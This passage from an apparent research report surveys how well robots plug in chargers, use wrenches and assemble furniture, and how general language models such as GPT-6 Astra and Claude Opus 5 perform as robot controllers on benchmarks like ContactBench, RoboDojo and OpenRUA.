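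In its six successes, π0.5 was slightly faster than a person using the hand-held gripper, who took 7.3 seconds. In most failures the prongs missed the slots. The 40-newton threshold is higher than the force needed for the tighter of the two real outlets, and well above what the printed ones needed, so a robot that exceeds it is pushing harder than the job requires. Xiang and colleagues saw π0.5 and Diffusion Policy do this when they kept pushing a misaligned charger against the outlet. Unlike the person in the demonstrations, the policies did not feel for the holes and adjust.

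### Why touch made no difference

Two of the four policies received images from soft fingertip sensors that show how an object presses into them. The recordings therefore included touch data from the prongs going into the slots, but neither policy learned to search for the slots by backing off and shifting the charger when it met resistance.

Xiang and colleagues give three reasons why touch added so little across their tasks. First, the sensors cover only the inner face of the fingertips, so they miss a knock on the back of a finger, which a person holding the gripper feels through the handle. Second, the policies failed to reproduce behaviour that depended on touch even when the sensors had picked up the relevant signal, most clearly with the charger. Third, the policies sometimes reacted to the wrong signal, for instance by stopping when an Allen key slipped in the gripper, although the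 screw was still loose.

The small amount of data may explain part of this. The 100 charger demonstrations average 8.4 seconds each, or 14 minutes in all, and the search for the holes takes up only a fraction of each one. That is very little data for learning how touch should change a movement. There were also too few trials to rank the policies. Six successes against four out of 30 could easily be luck, so the result shows that touch brought no large gain, but not that it made π0.5 worse.

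Touch did help in another experiment with the door. Xiang and colleagues trained the policies on a knob that needed a 60° turn, then changed it to need 80° without changing how it looked. Reactive Diffusion Policy turned the knob further and still opened the door 53% of the time, while the other three policies, including FTP-1, almost always failed.

Xing and colleagues found a much larger benefit from force and touch sensing. They trained one policy on three factory connectors, with 100 demonstrations each. It succeeded 58.7% of the time with a camera alone, and 97.8% when they added a force sensor at the wrist and touch sensors in the fingers. On the smallest connector, it succeeded 40% of the time with the camera alone, 89% with force added, and 96% with both force and touch.

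One likely reason for the difference is that a program made these demonstrations. The program had the socket's exact location, so it could start off-centre on purpose, touch the surface and then move straight to the socket. Every recording thus paired the feel of misalignment with the correct response, without a person's hesitations. The policy also had less to learn, because it controlled only the connector's position while the arm's controller regulated force. Its peak force averaged under 5 newtons. Cameras alone can still be enough for some tasks. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson says he had assumed that using a key would need force sensing, then learned that Physical Intelligence's robots did it by vision.

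### Robots that do plug things in

Five years ago, robots could already insert household plugs almost perfectly in a narrower version of the task. The robot in *InsertionNet* held a plug in front of a known type of socket. It inserted two-pin and three-pin mains plugs with a 100% success rate, averaged over 200 trials, and took 1.3 seconds with the two-pin plug. Its success rate with keys and HDMI plugs was 90.5%. A year later, the robot in *InsertionNet 2.0* (2022), which used two cameras and less contact, succeeded at least 97.5% of the time on each of 16 tasks.

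Later laboratory work has mostly tried to do this with less preparation or a wider range of parts. Epoch AI describes one study in which a robot inserted a USB stick, HDMI, DisplayPort and USB-C connectors with 100% success, but slowly, at 27 seconds each. The connectors were rigid, with no cable pulling on them. In *Behavioral Cloning for Robotic Connector Assembly* (2026), a robot with a monochrome camera and a force sensor learned to insert five connectors from about an hour of demonstrations, with an average success rate of 92.8%. That is below the near-100% that industrial automation needs, and each new connector requires new demonstrations.

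Parts that the robot has never handled are harder. Xing and colleagues tried their 97.8% policy on three connectors outside its training data, and it succeeded 29% of the time with one, 36% with another and 67% with an ordinary USB plug, which has a looser fit. After ten demonstrations with the 36% connector, the policy succeeded with it 90% of the time. A robot in *Touch2Insert* (2026) had no training on the parts and worked out the position of the socket by touching it. It inserted a Lightning plug 20 times out of 20 and a USB-C plug, which has a tighter fit, 13 times out of 20.

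In *Generalizable Robotic Insertion with World Models*, Hansen, Akinola and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy by trial and error on 90 pairs of parts and tested it on ten others. It succeeded 56% of the time on the new parts, compared with 7% for AutoMate, an earlier system. It succeeded 55% of the time on its training parts, so unfamiliar shapes did not lower its success rate, provided they resembled the training set. The remaining failures come from difficulty with insertion in general, especially where the part blocks the camera's view of the socket. All training and testing took place in simulation, and Hansen and colleagues expect blurry depth images and imperfect contact physics to cause further trouble on a real robot.

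Shan and colleagues got the best results on unfamiliar plugs, using a general language model, GPT-6 Astra, and no demonstrations. The model followed written instructions for insertion and chose the arm's movements from camera images and force and touch readings. Between its decisions, a controller limited the force. It fully inserted 136 out of 150 plugs across 15 types, including all ten power plugs and all ten desktop computer power leads. The average insertion took more than six minutes. On a real computer, with the lighting, background and socket positions changed, it succeeded in 29 out of 30 trials. Each trial began with the plug in the gripper and the socket in view.

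*ScaleVLA* (November 2026) comes closest to testing the whole lamp task. Its researchers built a robot policy on a very large image-and-text model, with 552 billion parameters, and used it to control a two-armed robot. The right arm picked up a phone charger and handed it to the left arm, which pushed it into a power strip and let go. With the charger near its usual starting place, the robot succeeded nine times out of ten. When the researchers shifted or turned the charger, or moved the power strip beyond most of the training positions, it succeeded eight times out of 15. Every failure in the familiar layout happened during insertion. Smaller models picked up and handed over the charger about as quickly, but they were slower and less reliable at plugging it in.

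Robots have the highest success rates in factories. Yicai's *China's CATL Deploys Embodied Intelligent Robots at Luoyang Battery Plant* reports that the battery maker CATL put robots called Xiao Mo to work on a production line in December 2025. They plug high-voltage test connectors into finished battery packs. The connectors are on flexible cables, so the job has some of the difficulty of handling a lamp cord. Pandaily's *World's First* reports that more than 99% of the insertions succeed, which is CATL's own figure, and that the robots work as fast as experienced staff. All About Industries' *Automation Humanoid Robots in Battery Production at CATL* adds that the robot adjusts its force as it inserts the cable and reports any bad connections it detects.

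### How 99% and 20% can both be right

π0.5 got a charger into an outlet six times out of 30 in ContactBench. In the *ScaleVLA* experiment, a policy built on the image-and-text part of π0.5 plugged in a charger eight times out of ten, and it had to pick the charger up first. The plug is much the same, so most of the gap must come from the set-up.

ContactBench moved the outlet around within a 15 cm square, while most of the training and the ten familiar trials for *ScaleVLA* began near one reference position. When the charger or power strip moved from its usual place, the π0.5 version dropped to seven successes out of 15. That version also trained on extra recordings of the insertion alone, and it had an overhead camera as well as one on each wrist. Its successful trials took a median of 81 seconds for the insertion alone, so many would have counted as failures on ContactBench, which stops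 the robot after one minute.

A factory can go much further in the same direction. CATL's robot makes the same connection all day at one station, where battery packs arrive in roughly the same place. Engineers can spend months on that one job, and the robot can call for help when a connection fails. CATL also chose a job that suited the robot, whereas Xiang and colleagues picked six tasks they considered among the hardest their arm could attempt.

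Neither number predicts what a robot would score in a living room. The 99% comes from a setting that engineers adapted to the robot, and the 20% comes from a policy given 14 minutes of demonstrations of the task. Either figure is relevant to lamps only to the extent that the test included the difficulties of a living room, such as an unfamiliar socket, a loose cord, furniture in the way or an unfamiliar lamp.

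Developers have started to focus on the steps where robots fail. Physical Intelligence reported in March 2026 that its general model could often do the broad part of tasks such as inserting a power cord, but that success depended on the final phase of contact, where tiny errors in position, angle or timing cause failure. The company therefore used reinforcement learning to improve the policy on that phase.

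### How small failures add up

A lamp lights only if every step works. Suppose a robot gets each of the seven steps right 90% of the time and that any mistake ruins the job. The chance of success is then

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

or about 48%, although no single step looks bad. At 99% per step the whole job succeeds 93% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 99.3% of the time. The level 5 standard based on Moravec's customers, one failure in about 3,600 jobs, allows only one mistake in roughly 25,000 steps if each job has seven.

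The hardest step largely determines how often the whole task succeeds. If inserting the plug works 20% of the time and the other six steps each work 99% of the time, the lamp lights in about 19% of attempts. Making those six steps perfect would raise this only to 20%, while raising insertion to 90% would bring it to about 85%.

Multiplying the success rates of the steps assumes that failures are independent, but in practice they are not. Poor light makes it harder both to find the socket and to line up the prongs, so those failures tend to happen together, and the true success rate is somewhat higher than the product. Errors that carry over from one step to the next have the opposite effect. A robot may pick up the plug but hold it slightly crooked, which makes it less likely to line up the prongs than in a test that starts with the plug straight in the gripper.

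Retrying has the largest effect on the odds. If the robot notices a failed step and tries again, with the same 90% chance, the step succeeds 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the time and the whole job rises from 48% to 93%. This only works if the robot notices the failure and does something different, which the ContactBench policies did not do when the charger met the plate. The robot must also be able to undo the failure, which it can't do if the lamp has fallen off the table.

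### Where the lamp stands on the five levels

By 2021, robots that started with the plug already in the gripper had reached level 2 for insertion (success counted over repeated trials in a fixed set-up). Shan and colleagues' work is good evidence for level 3, which requires new objects, and Xing and colleagues' results of 29% to 67% are weaker evidence. The 29 successes in 30 attempts on a real computer under changed lighting are a step towards level 4, though still in a laboratory. By CATL's own account, its robot comes near level 5 for one connection in one factory.

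None of these experiments tests the whole job of picking up a limp lamp cord, plugging it in behind something and then working the switch. The charger experiment for *ScaleVLA* covers picking up, turning, lining up, pushing and letting go, with 90% success over ten trials, which is level 2 evidence for much of the sequence. But the charger lay close to its usual place and had no cord to untangle, and no furniture blocked the power strip. To reach level 4, a developer would have to count every attempt in unfamiliar rooms, from the spoken request to the light coming on.

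## Using a wrench and other hand tools

A robot moving a cup controls it directly with its fingers, but to turn a nut with a wrench, it has to control the contact between the jaws and the nut while holding only the handle. Xiang and colleagues call this extrinsic contact. The robot can sense the nut only through changes in how the handle presses on its fingers. Small errors also grow along the tool, so on a 20 cm wrench, a 1° error at the handle moves the jaws by 3.5 mm.

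A wrench only rests on its nut, so it can slip, come off or apply the wrong force at any point in the pull. A plug has the same problem briefly, until the prongs are in and the slots guide them. A door handle has a hinge that keeps it on its path.

### Tightening one nut

The robot first has to pick up the wrench, which usually lies flat on a bench, where a gripper can't easily get its fingers around it. People slide a thin object to the edge of the table or lever it up with a fingertip, but this is difficult for robots. When Xiang and colleagues tested two policies on picking up a thin card from a platform, Diffusion Policy succeeded 14 times out of 30 and π0.5 twice. A wrench should be easier because it is thicker than a card.

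The grip used to pick up a tool is often wrong for using it. A person picks up a wrench near the middle with a few fingertips, then lets it slide through the hand until the palm is near the end. A gripper with two flat fingers has few ways to change its grip. It can let the wrench slide between its fingers, often by pushing it against something, or put it down and pick it up again.

The robot then has to fit the wrench's jaws around the nut. The jaws are only a fraction of a millimetre wider than the nut, and they fit only when they are parallel to two of its six sides. If they catch just the corners, a hard pull rounds the corners off.

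Next comes the pull. Suppose the nut needs 10 newton-metres (N·m) of torque, or turning force, which is about right for a common 6 mm steel bolt. Torque is force multiplied by distance from the nut, so with a 20 cm wrench the robot needs

force = 10 N·m ÷ 0.2 m = 50 N

at the end of the handle, roughly the weight of 5 kg. If it grips the handle halfway along, it needs 100 N.

The direction of the pull matters too. If the robot pulls 30° away from a right angle to the handle, it needs 58 N to get the same torque, and the 29 N component along the handle can pull an open jaw off the nut. If it pulls 1 cm above the level of the jaws, it also applies a 0.5 N·m torque that tips the wrench sideways.

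All this force has to pass through the grip. If two fingers press on the flat faces of the handle and the friction coefficient is 0.5, each has to squeeze with 50 N to stop the handle sliding. The handle also turns as it swings, so it twists between the fingers unless the wrist turns at the same rate. A person's hand wraps around the handle and easily resists this twisting, but a gripper's two small pads hold it at only one spot.

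The robot can avoid the problem by turning its wrist directly above the nut only if the wrist is strong. The compact wrist in *DexWrist* (Peticco, Ulloa and colleagues, 2025) is rated for 3.75 N·m, well short of 10 N·m. Robot fingers are weaker still. In *Mana* (2026), a robot hand worked tongs, pliers, syringes and clothespins with forces of 3 to 7 N. That is enough to close small pliers, but turning a wrench requires the arm to pull while the hand holds on.

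After each pull, the robot has to lift the wrench off the nut, swing it back and seat it again. A six-sided nut looks the same every 60°, so the robot can turn it 60° per pull. A nut on a 6 mm bolt typically moves 1 mm per turn, so running it down 10 mm of thread this way would take sixty pulls. People therefore spin the nut down with their fingers and use the wrench only at the end.

Resetting between turns is hard even without a tool. *Hybrid Control for Robotic Nut Tightening Task* (2025) describes a simulated gripper that turned a nut directly. It succeeded in all ten trials with the smallest random shifts in starting positions, but in only five of ten when the limit on those shifts was 50% larger. One completed turn counted as a success, and most failures occurred when the software could not plan a way to back off. In *MOTIO* (2026), a program used a humanoid's hand to close a bench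 vise in four half-turns of seven seconds each, releasing the bar and gripping it again between turns.

Finally, the robot has to stop at the right tightness. A loose nut works free and an overtightened one can strip its thread, but the two may look identical. Most people judge tightness by feel. A robot with a force sensor at its wrist can instead calculate the torque by multiplying the measured pull by the length of the wrench, which may give it an advantage if its control policy uses that measurement.

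### What ContactBench measured

"Tighten nut with wrench" is one of the 36 tasks in ContactBench, but not one of the six on which Xiang and colleagues tested policies. The task starts with the wrench in the robot's grip and the nut already on the thread, so the robot skips the first two steps. The robot also only has to tighten the nut enough that it stays still under a small force, which may take far less than 10 N·m of torque.

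The two tests closest to using a wrench were tightening a screw with an Allen key and threading a nut onto a screw with the gripper alone. An Allen key is an L-shaped bar that fits into a six-sided hole in the screw's head. The Allen key and the nut both started in the gripper. As with the charger, each policy learned from 100 demonstrations and had one minute per trial.

| Policy | Allen key, successes in 30 | Threading a nut, successes in 30 |
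|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 0 | 8 |
| Reactive Diffusion Policy | 0 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 17 | 14 |
| FTP-1 | 3 | 14 |

π0.5's 17 successes with the Allen key were the best result on any of the six tasks except opening the door. Its successful trials took one and a half times as long as a person's 19.7 seconds. This is fairly good for a policy with one camera, no sense of touch and 35 minutes of demonstrations.

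Diffusion Policy's zero is a little misleading, because it completed 58% of the task's checkpoints on average. A trial counts as a success only if the robot stops and moves away, but the vision-only policies tended to keep tightening after the screw was tight, lifting the key, seating it and turning it again. Diffusion Policy got stuck in such loops more often than π0.5. The key tilts in the gripper when the screw becomes tight, but a moment later a tight screw looks like a loose one, and neither policy has a memory of what it has already done.

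The two policies with touch sensing often made the opposite mistake, stopping as soon as the key slipped. According to Xiang and colleagues, the sign of a tight screw is a strong twist in the plane of the finger pads. The sensors could detect that twist, but the policies had not learned to wait for it.

Failures with the nut were mainly due to misalignment, as a small sideways error made the nut fall off before the threads caught. FTP-1 and π0.5 each succeeded 14 times, but FTP-1 pushed harder than 40 newtons in 83% of its trials, compared with 27% for π0.5. Some of the force came from the fingers hitting the block that held the screw.

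A general language model had similar trouble in *HexaShell* (2026), where an AI coding agent wrote programs to control a robot that had to seat three nuts on bolts fixed to a table. In all 20 failed runs without written instructions for the task, the agent kept turning nuts in both directions until it ran out of steps. Of its 474 turns in those runs, 150 were in the loosening direction. In one run with written instructions, it seated all three nuts in 441 of the 1,900 steps allowed. The instructions included the measured height of a seated nut, which sat as little as 2 mm lower than one resting on the tip of its bolt. Those heights apply only to that table and those bolts, so the success doesn't show that the agent could judge tightness in other setups.

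### Trials with a real wrench

No published trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to count how often a robot succeeds with an ordinary open-ended wrench. MIT has published photographs of a real robot hand using a spatula, knife, hammer and wrench, but the caption doesn't give the number of attempts or the success rate.

The closest trial with counted results used a T-handle wrench, a straight shaft with a crossbar that a person turns like a large screwdriver. In *DexMimicAnything*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a five-fingered hand made by their company, Wuji Technology. They recorded 40 hours of people turning and sliding simple blocks and bars within one hand, and trained a single policy in simulation to copy such motions. They then tested the policy on the real hand with tools that were not in the training data.

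The robot tightened a screw with the T-handle wrench in 8 out of 15 trials when it followed a recorded human motion, and in 10 out of 15 when a person wearing a sensor glove steered it live. In both cases, this was the lowest success rate of the six tool tasks. The robot drove a nail with a hammer in 13 and 14 out of 15 trials, respectively. Yang and colleagues say the wrench did poorly because it has to fit into the screw, and the policy doesn't receive the screw's position. The live operator could see the screw and correct the aim, which probably explains the two extra successes.

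These trials test how well the hand can hold and turn a tool, but they provide little evidence about autonomous use. A person planned the whole task, including the path of the wrist, and the policy controlled only the fingers. A motion-capture system tracked the tool using markers that a mechanic's wrench wouldn't have. The T-shaped tool also turns around its own axis, so the robot avoids the sideways pull that makes an ordinary wrench hard to hold.

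A leading language model, GPT-6 Astra, has also failed to remove a nut without a wrench. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested it on removing an already loosened nut with two arms, one of which had to hold the bolt. It failed all three real attempts and all three simulated ones. The gripper can't turn far enough in one grasp, so it has to let go and grip the nut again without turning it back. In one recorded failure, both grippers reached the parts, but the arms couldn't get into the positions needed for the next turns. The model failed all twelve real trials of the four tasks that combine changing contacts with controlling force, although it succeeded in 12 of 15 trials that mainly required placing or aligning something. Each task had only three attempts, but the difference between the two kinds of task is clear.

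### Hands with many fingers

Much of the recent work on tools uses hands with several fingers, because they can shift a tool from the grip used to pick it up to the one needed to use it. *Dexterous Point Policy* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) reported an average success rate of 63.9% on "manipulation and tool use" without any robot demonstrations.

The policy represents a hand as six points, the wrist and the five fingertips, which a person and a robot have in common. It learned general hand movements from about a million short clips of people, totaling 240 hours. The researchers then filmed 100 bare-handed demonstrations of each task. The points don't show how hard the hand is gripping, because they stop moving once it has closed on something. So a person marked which fingertips were touching the object in each demonstration. When the policy predicts contact, the robot closes those fingers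 slightly further.

The 63.9% is an average of three tasks with 24 trials each. The robot opened a microwave door 21 times, swept up debris with a hand brush 15 times, and aimed and squeezed a spray bottle 10 times. Only the brush and the bottle are tools, and the average for those two tasks is 52%. Kim and colleagues trained a separate policy for each task, and the brush and the bottle always started in the same place. Only the debris and the spray target were moved between trials, among four positions. The result is still impressive because an earlier model that they adapted to the same demonstrations averaged 1.4%. But the remaining failures came mostly from imprecise aim and too little force, and using a wrench takes more precision and force than these tasks.

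In *SimToolReal* (2026), a policy trained in simulation used 12 tools it had not been trained on, none of them a wrench, in 120 real-world trials. The policy did worse with thin tools than thick ones, and worse with a 331-gram mallet than with a 36-gram claw hammer. Screwdrivers were the hardest category, because the hand has to turn the tool into position and then keep spinning it. A steel wrench is thin and heavy, so it would probably be among the harder tools.

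*EigenDEXplore* (2026) shows how much the grip matters. A comparison policy usually pinched the tool between the pad of the middle finger and the backs of its neighbours, a hold with little friction. Averaged across hammering, wiping, scooping and brushing, it reached 33% of the target positions, while a policy that learned a more stable grip reached 82%. These figures measure progress through a movement. A robot can follow a hammer's path without driving the nail, so the figures can't be compared with success rates.

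Recognising how to use an unfamiliar tool is a separate skill. *A²-VLA* (2026) describes a system that works out which part of a tool can do the job, such as a curved section near the tip that can hook a ring. On real robots, it succeeded 46% of the time with the tools from its demonstrations, compared with 22% for π0.5. Someone who knows how a wrench works can see that a different wrench fits the same nut, or that pliers might do instead. A robot needs a similar ability to work from an ordinary toolbox.

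Demo videos can make robots look more capable than these numbers do. In *DexLink Hand* (2026), a hand gripped a nut with pliers and picked up a tiny component with tweezers, but its makers had set the finger positions for each stage by hand, so the demonstrations show only that the hardware can hold the tools. A video covered in Electronics360's *Watch as a backdrivable robot hand rapidly threads a nut* (2025) shows a hand from the start-up Kyber Labs spinning a nut along a bolt at high speed. The company says the footage isn't sped up. The hand's fingers give way when the nut pushes back, which lets them adapt to the nut's shape. Spinning a nut this way could replace dozens of wrench swings, though tightening it is a separate task.

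### Furniture assembly

Putting together a shelf combines most of these skills. The assembler has to sort the parts, hold two of them in line, start and tighten each screw, then repeat this as the structure gets larger and more awkward.

In February 2026, Epoch AI set a demanding standard for robots using hand tools. A robot should assemble something like an IKEA dressing table, without having trained on that model, in at most four times as long as an average person takes, and the result should be sturdy enough to use. Epoch AI put the task in its lowest category, "early research stage".

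The best example found was a robot at Berkeley that helped build a simple IKEA shelf. The robot picked up the planks and held them precisely in place while a person put in all the screws. It handled only one type of plank and no screws or brackets, and the last plank had handles made specially for the robot. Nobody showed it working on other furniture. The robot did the work of a helper who holds things steady, though a video of the finished shelf could easily suggest that it had done the assembly.

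ContactBench includes a newer, smaller assembly task, "assemble toy block," in which a robot must take two screws and two nuts from bins and use the tools provided to join two halves of a block. Xiang and colleagues recorded people doing the task but did not test any policies on it. Their results with single screws suggest why robots can't yet assemble a whole piece of furniture. π0.5 tightened a screw in 57% of attempts when it started with the Allen key already in its gripper. At that rate, a robot would tighten eight screws in a row about once in a hundred attempts.

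Xiang and colleagues class FurnitureBench, a well-known furniture-assembly benchmark, among those that use loosely fitting 3D-printed parts. A robot may therefore assemble one of its tables without tightening anything against real resistance.

### Machines that tighten bolts all day

Factories have automated bolt-tightening for decades, mostly without wrenches. A typical station has a motorised socket on the end of an arm or a fixed frame. A clamp holds the workpiece in the same position every time, and a feeder delivers each screw the right way up. The machine moves the socket to stored coordinates and spins it until a sensor registers the set torque.

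A bolting machine with a built-in socket avoids nearly every step that makes a wrench hard to use. It has no separate tool to pick up or regrip, and a solid mount takes the reaction force that could twist a wrench out of a robot's fingers. The socket surrounds all six corners of the bolt head and turns continuously, so it doesn't have to be lifted off and reset. The motor's torque reading shows when the bolt is tight enough, and a jump in torque after too few turns can reveal a crossed thread. The clamp and the feeder do most of the alignment. Some jobs have a purpose-built tool. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) cites one that engineers developed for a bolt in the inner wall of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor.

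Manufacturers are now trying more flexible robots on this kind of work. According to eWeek's *Xiaomi’s New Humanoid Robot Installs Nuts, Sorts Panels in EV Factory Trial* (2026), the Chinese company Xiaomi spent about four months training a humanoid robot in its electric car factory on jobs that included installing nuts. The article gives no success rate.

A robot with a built-in socket may be a better choice than one that can use a wrench if the only goal is to tighten bolts. Yu and colleagues note that a gripper that could keep turning without letting go would make their unscrewing tasks easier. A forecast about robots using wrenches therefore depends on whether a built-in tool could do the job instead. It often can on a production line, but a plumber or mechanic has to reach fasteners of many sizes in places where a motorised socket may not fit.

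Scripted bolt-tightening reaches level 5 of the five levels of evidence at its own station, where it runs unattended and fails rarely enough for the factory to accept. The evidence for an ordinary hand-held wrench is level 1 at best, well behind the lamp. The T-handle wrench was new to the policy and its trials were counted, which would be weak level 3 evidence if a person had not supplied the motion. The best evidence for autonomous work with a similar tool is level 2, from the Allen key, which had 17 successes out of 30.

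## General language models as robot controllers

OpenAI released the language model GPT-6 Astra for general use in September 2026. Within weeks, several research groups were using it to steer robot arms without training it on robot control for the task. If this approach works, progress on text, images and code could also improve robots, and forecasts about tasks such as plugging in a lamp or using a wrench would have to account for that.

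### How the control loop works

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, set two rules for a language model acting as a policy. No trained robot policy may sit between the model and the arm, and nobody may train the model further on robots or on the task. Their simulated robot has two arms, and each turn has four steps:

1. The model receives the instruction, pictures from a head camera and two wrist cameras, and the position and angle of each gripper in numbers.
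2. It replies with a target for one or both grippers, giving a position in metres, three angles and how far the gripper should open.
3. Ordinary software works out the joint movements and carries them out. If the arm can't reach the target, it stays still and the model gets an error message.
4. The model receives new pictures and a figure for how far the gripper ended up from the target, then picks the next move.

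The model has up to 100 turns per attempt. It gets no depth measurements, so it has to judge distances from the pictures.

In one recorded attempt, GPT-6 Astra picked up a pair of scissors in 19 turns, although Zhang and colleagues had secretly reversed the sign of every coordinate. The gripper went the wrong way at first. When the wrist camera showed the near edge of the table, the model wrote that it had forward and back reversed, and it began to correct its aim. After closing the gripper, it raised the scissors a few millimetres to check the grip before lifting them properly. It succeeded in four of eight attempts with reversed coordinates and in all eight with every picture upside down. The permitted ranges in its instructions had also changed sign, which may have helped it in the attempts with reversed coordinates.

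Controlling a robot this way is slow. Physical Intelligence's models send a robot two or three new chunks of movement a second, whereas a language model may take many seconds over a single move. Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, found that GPT-6 Astra took 28 minutes per attempt on RoboDojo, a set of simulated two-armed tasks, more than ten times as long as the trained policies they compared it with. On simpler one-armed tasks it took about eight minutes.

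Controlling a robot with a general language model is also expensive, because AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text or image, and the simpler tasks used about a million tokens per attempt. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) reports 1.13 billion tokens over 50 attempts on RoboDojo, or about 23 million each.

Several of these simulators pause while the model computes. The pause matters little when an arm is holding still above a table, but it hides a serious problem with anything that moves by itself. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, a July report from Anthropic, estimate that balancing a legged robot takes about 83 corrections a second. The models they tested could answer only once every few seconds.

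### RoboDojo

RoboDojo has 42 simulated tasks in five groups: generalization (coping with changed scenes), precision, long sequences of steps, memory, and open-ended instructions in words or pictures. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 50 attempts at each task, 2,100 in all, and compared its results with those of the 40 robot policies on the public leaderboard on 10 September 2026. Astra's success rate was 22.48%, compared with 19.34% for DM0.5, the best of the 40 policies.

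| Group of tasks | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.5 | DM0.5 | Best public policy in that group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 30.5% | 0% | 11.0% | 17.0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 0% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 0% | 19.5% | 32.3% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 1.7% | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.8% | 2.1% | 4.4% |
| Average | 22.5% | 0.9% | 19.3% | 19.3% |

The older GPT-5.5 used the same interface and succeeded 0.88% of the time, so the software around the model can't explain Astra's result. DeepSeek-Flash, which had only ten attempts per task, succeeded 1.92% of the time. In September, most language models couldn't control a robot arm.

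Astra leads in only two of the five groups. It did best on tasks where a robot has to work out what a person wants. It arranged digits into the largest possible number 60% of the time, compared with 4.7% for the best public policy, and completed equations 40% of the time, which no public policy ever did. But it never succeeded at inserting tubes into a rack, which DM0.5 did 59.3% of the time. It also failed all 50 attempts at a Mahjong task, though it picked out the correct tile in one recorded attempt, while a public policy succeeded 90% of the time. When it tried to build a tower, it knocked over the blocks already standing as it reached for the next one.

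Two of the precision tasks resemble plugging in a lamp and using a wrench. Astra scored 0 out of 100 at plugging in a charger, on a scale that gives credit for partial progress. The four strongest public policies also did poorly, scoring between 0.7 and 4. Astra scored 36 at fastening screws, close to DM0.5's 40.

The language models' lead over the public policies is slightly less secure than the ranking suggests. They received a written description of each task and its scoring stages, which the public policies did not. Astra's scores also come from a single run, although Zhou and colleagues later got a similar figure of 26.9% with their own software, ten attempts per task and worked examples in the prompt. The top-ranked model still fails nearly four times in five, so it is not close to useful.

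Two studies disagree on whether worked examples help. Zhang and colleagues repeated 340 of the attempts with a demonstration of the same task in a different layout. Success fell from 22.9% to 17.9% when the demonstration consisted of pictures and gripper positions, and to 12.9% when it was a written description. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on five one-armed tasks, a combination of pictures, written steps and recorded movements raised success from 64% to 86%. One possible reason for the difference is that a demonstration helps when the scene is nearly the same but misleads when the objects have moved, because the model may copy the old positions.

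### Unfamiliar scenes and mirrors

Language models outperform trained policies most in situations that the policies' training did not cover. The Galbot Team tested Astra on ten tasks from RoboLab, a simulated benchmark with no training data for its test tasks. Most require one arm to pick up the right object and put it in the right place, and a few require stacking blocks or turning a mug upright. Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts. π0.5, the Physical Intelligence model that did best on several ContactBench tasks, succeeded in 18 of 50, and two other trained policies succeeded in 18 and 17. π0.5 had learned from a large collection of recordings from the same type of arm, but not from these tasks.

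This is strong evidence that a general model can handle ordinary picking and placing without task-specific training. But none of the ten tasks involves pushing one part into another, so the result gives little evidence about whether the model could insert a plug.

Astra has the same advantage around mirrors, which many homes have. In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added one upright mirror, two upright mirrors or a reflective tabletop to eight RoboDojo tasks on which leading policies do fairly well. Without mirrors, the four trained policies and Astra all succeeded between 61% and 73% of the time. With mirrors, the trained policies' success rates fell by an average of 41 to 57 percentage points, and one policy fell from 66.7% to 4.2% on the reflective tabletop. Astra's success rate fell 11 points, from 65.0% to an average of 54.2%.

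Some of the trained policies' failures look like attempts to grasp a reflection, and others like misjudgements of where the real object was. Because a mirror is also an obstacle, Liu and colleagues repeated the test on two policies with non-reflective panels of the same shape. In 120 matched attempts with two panels in place, one policy failed only with the mirrors 25 times and only with the plain panels twice, so the reflections must account for most of the difference. π0.5 and another trained policy also did worse near mirrors on real robots.

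Astra made 40 attempts per arrangement, so its true loss could be anywhere from about 2 to 20 points. It also bumped into the mirrors more often than any other policy, in 55% of attempts with one mirror and 85% with two. It seems better at telling a reflection from an object, but not at keeping its arm clear of the mirrors.

### Writing the control program

A language model can also write a program that controls the arm, instead of naming each pose itself. In *OpenRUA*, Chu, Barr and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents access to a simulated robot through ROS 2, the standard software for reading a robot's sensors and sending it commands. The agents received some documentation and a few basic tools, but no demonstrations.

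Programs matter when a robot touches things because they can react much faster than the model. The model may need half a minute to choose a move, but a program it wrote earlier can check the force sensor continuously and stop the arm when the force jumps. Claude Opus 5 wrote programs with this kind of feedback in about half of 1,500 attempts. One program pulled a drawer open in short bursts and checked after each burst that the handle was still in the gripper.

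With this set-up, Opus 5 succeeded in 99.0% of its attempts at the seven tasks in the CaP-Bench benchmark. In one task, it fitted a nut with a handle over a peg in all 100 attempts. Earlier coding agents had succeeded between 0 and 9% of the time, and Chu and colleagues attribute the difference to force readings, which the earlier agents' tools did not supply. The task involves no thread or turning, so it is more like plugging in a lamp than using a wrench.

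Opus 5 also succeeded 87.0% of the time on LIBERO-PRO, which takes a popular set of simulated household tasks and changes the positions of the objects or the goal. Some trained policies score above 90% on the original tasks and zero on the changed ones. Over the six settings that both attempted, π0.5 averaged 12.8% and Opus 5 averaged 91.8%. In a simulated kitchen where the robot also had to drive around, Opus 5 averaged only 39.4%, and 28.1% on multi-step tasks of a kind that the trained policies had not seen.

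All of this took place in simulation with clean sensor data. A person might not count some of the failures that Chu and colleagues examined. In 14 attempts, for example, the agent opened a drawer by 62 to 136 mm, but the scoring rule required more than 140 mm. About a quarter of the failures examined were plain mistakes by the agent, such as letting go of an object before the arm had arrived.

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried a similar approach on a real arm in *MAESTRO*. They gave a Google model that specialises in reasoning about physical scenes tools for finding objects, measuring distance, choosing a grip and planning a path. The system made more progress on average than π0.5 on six of eight tabletop tasks, with five attempts at each task. π0.5 did better at folding a towel and hanging a mug on a holder, where the movement itself is the hard part. When the researchers removed the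 software that checks and retries each step, the system's average progress fell from 77% to 33%.

### Supervising a trained policy

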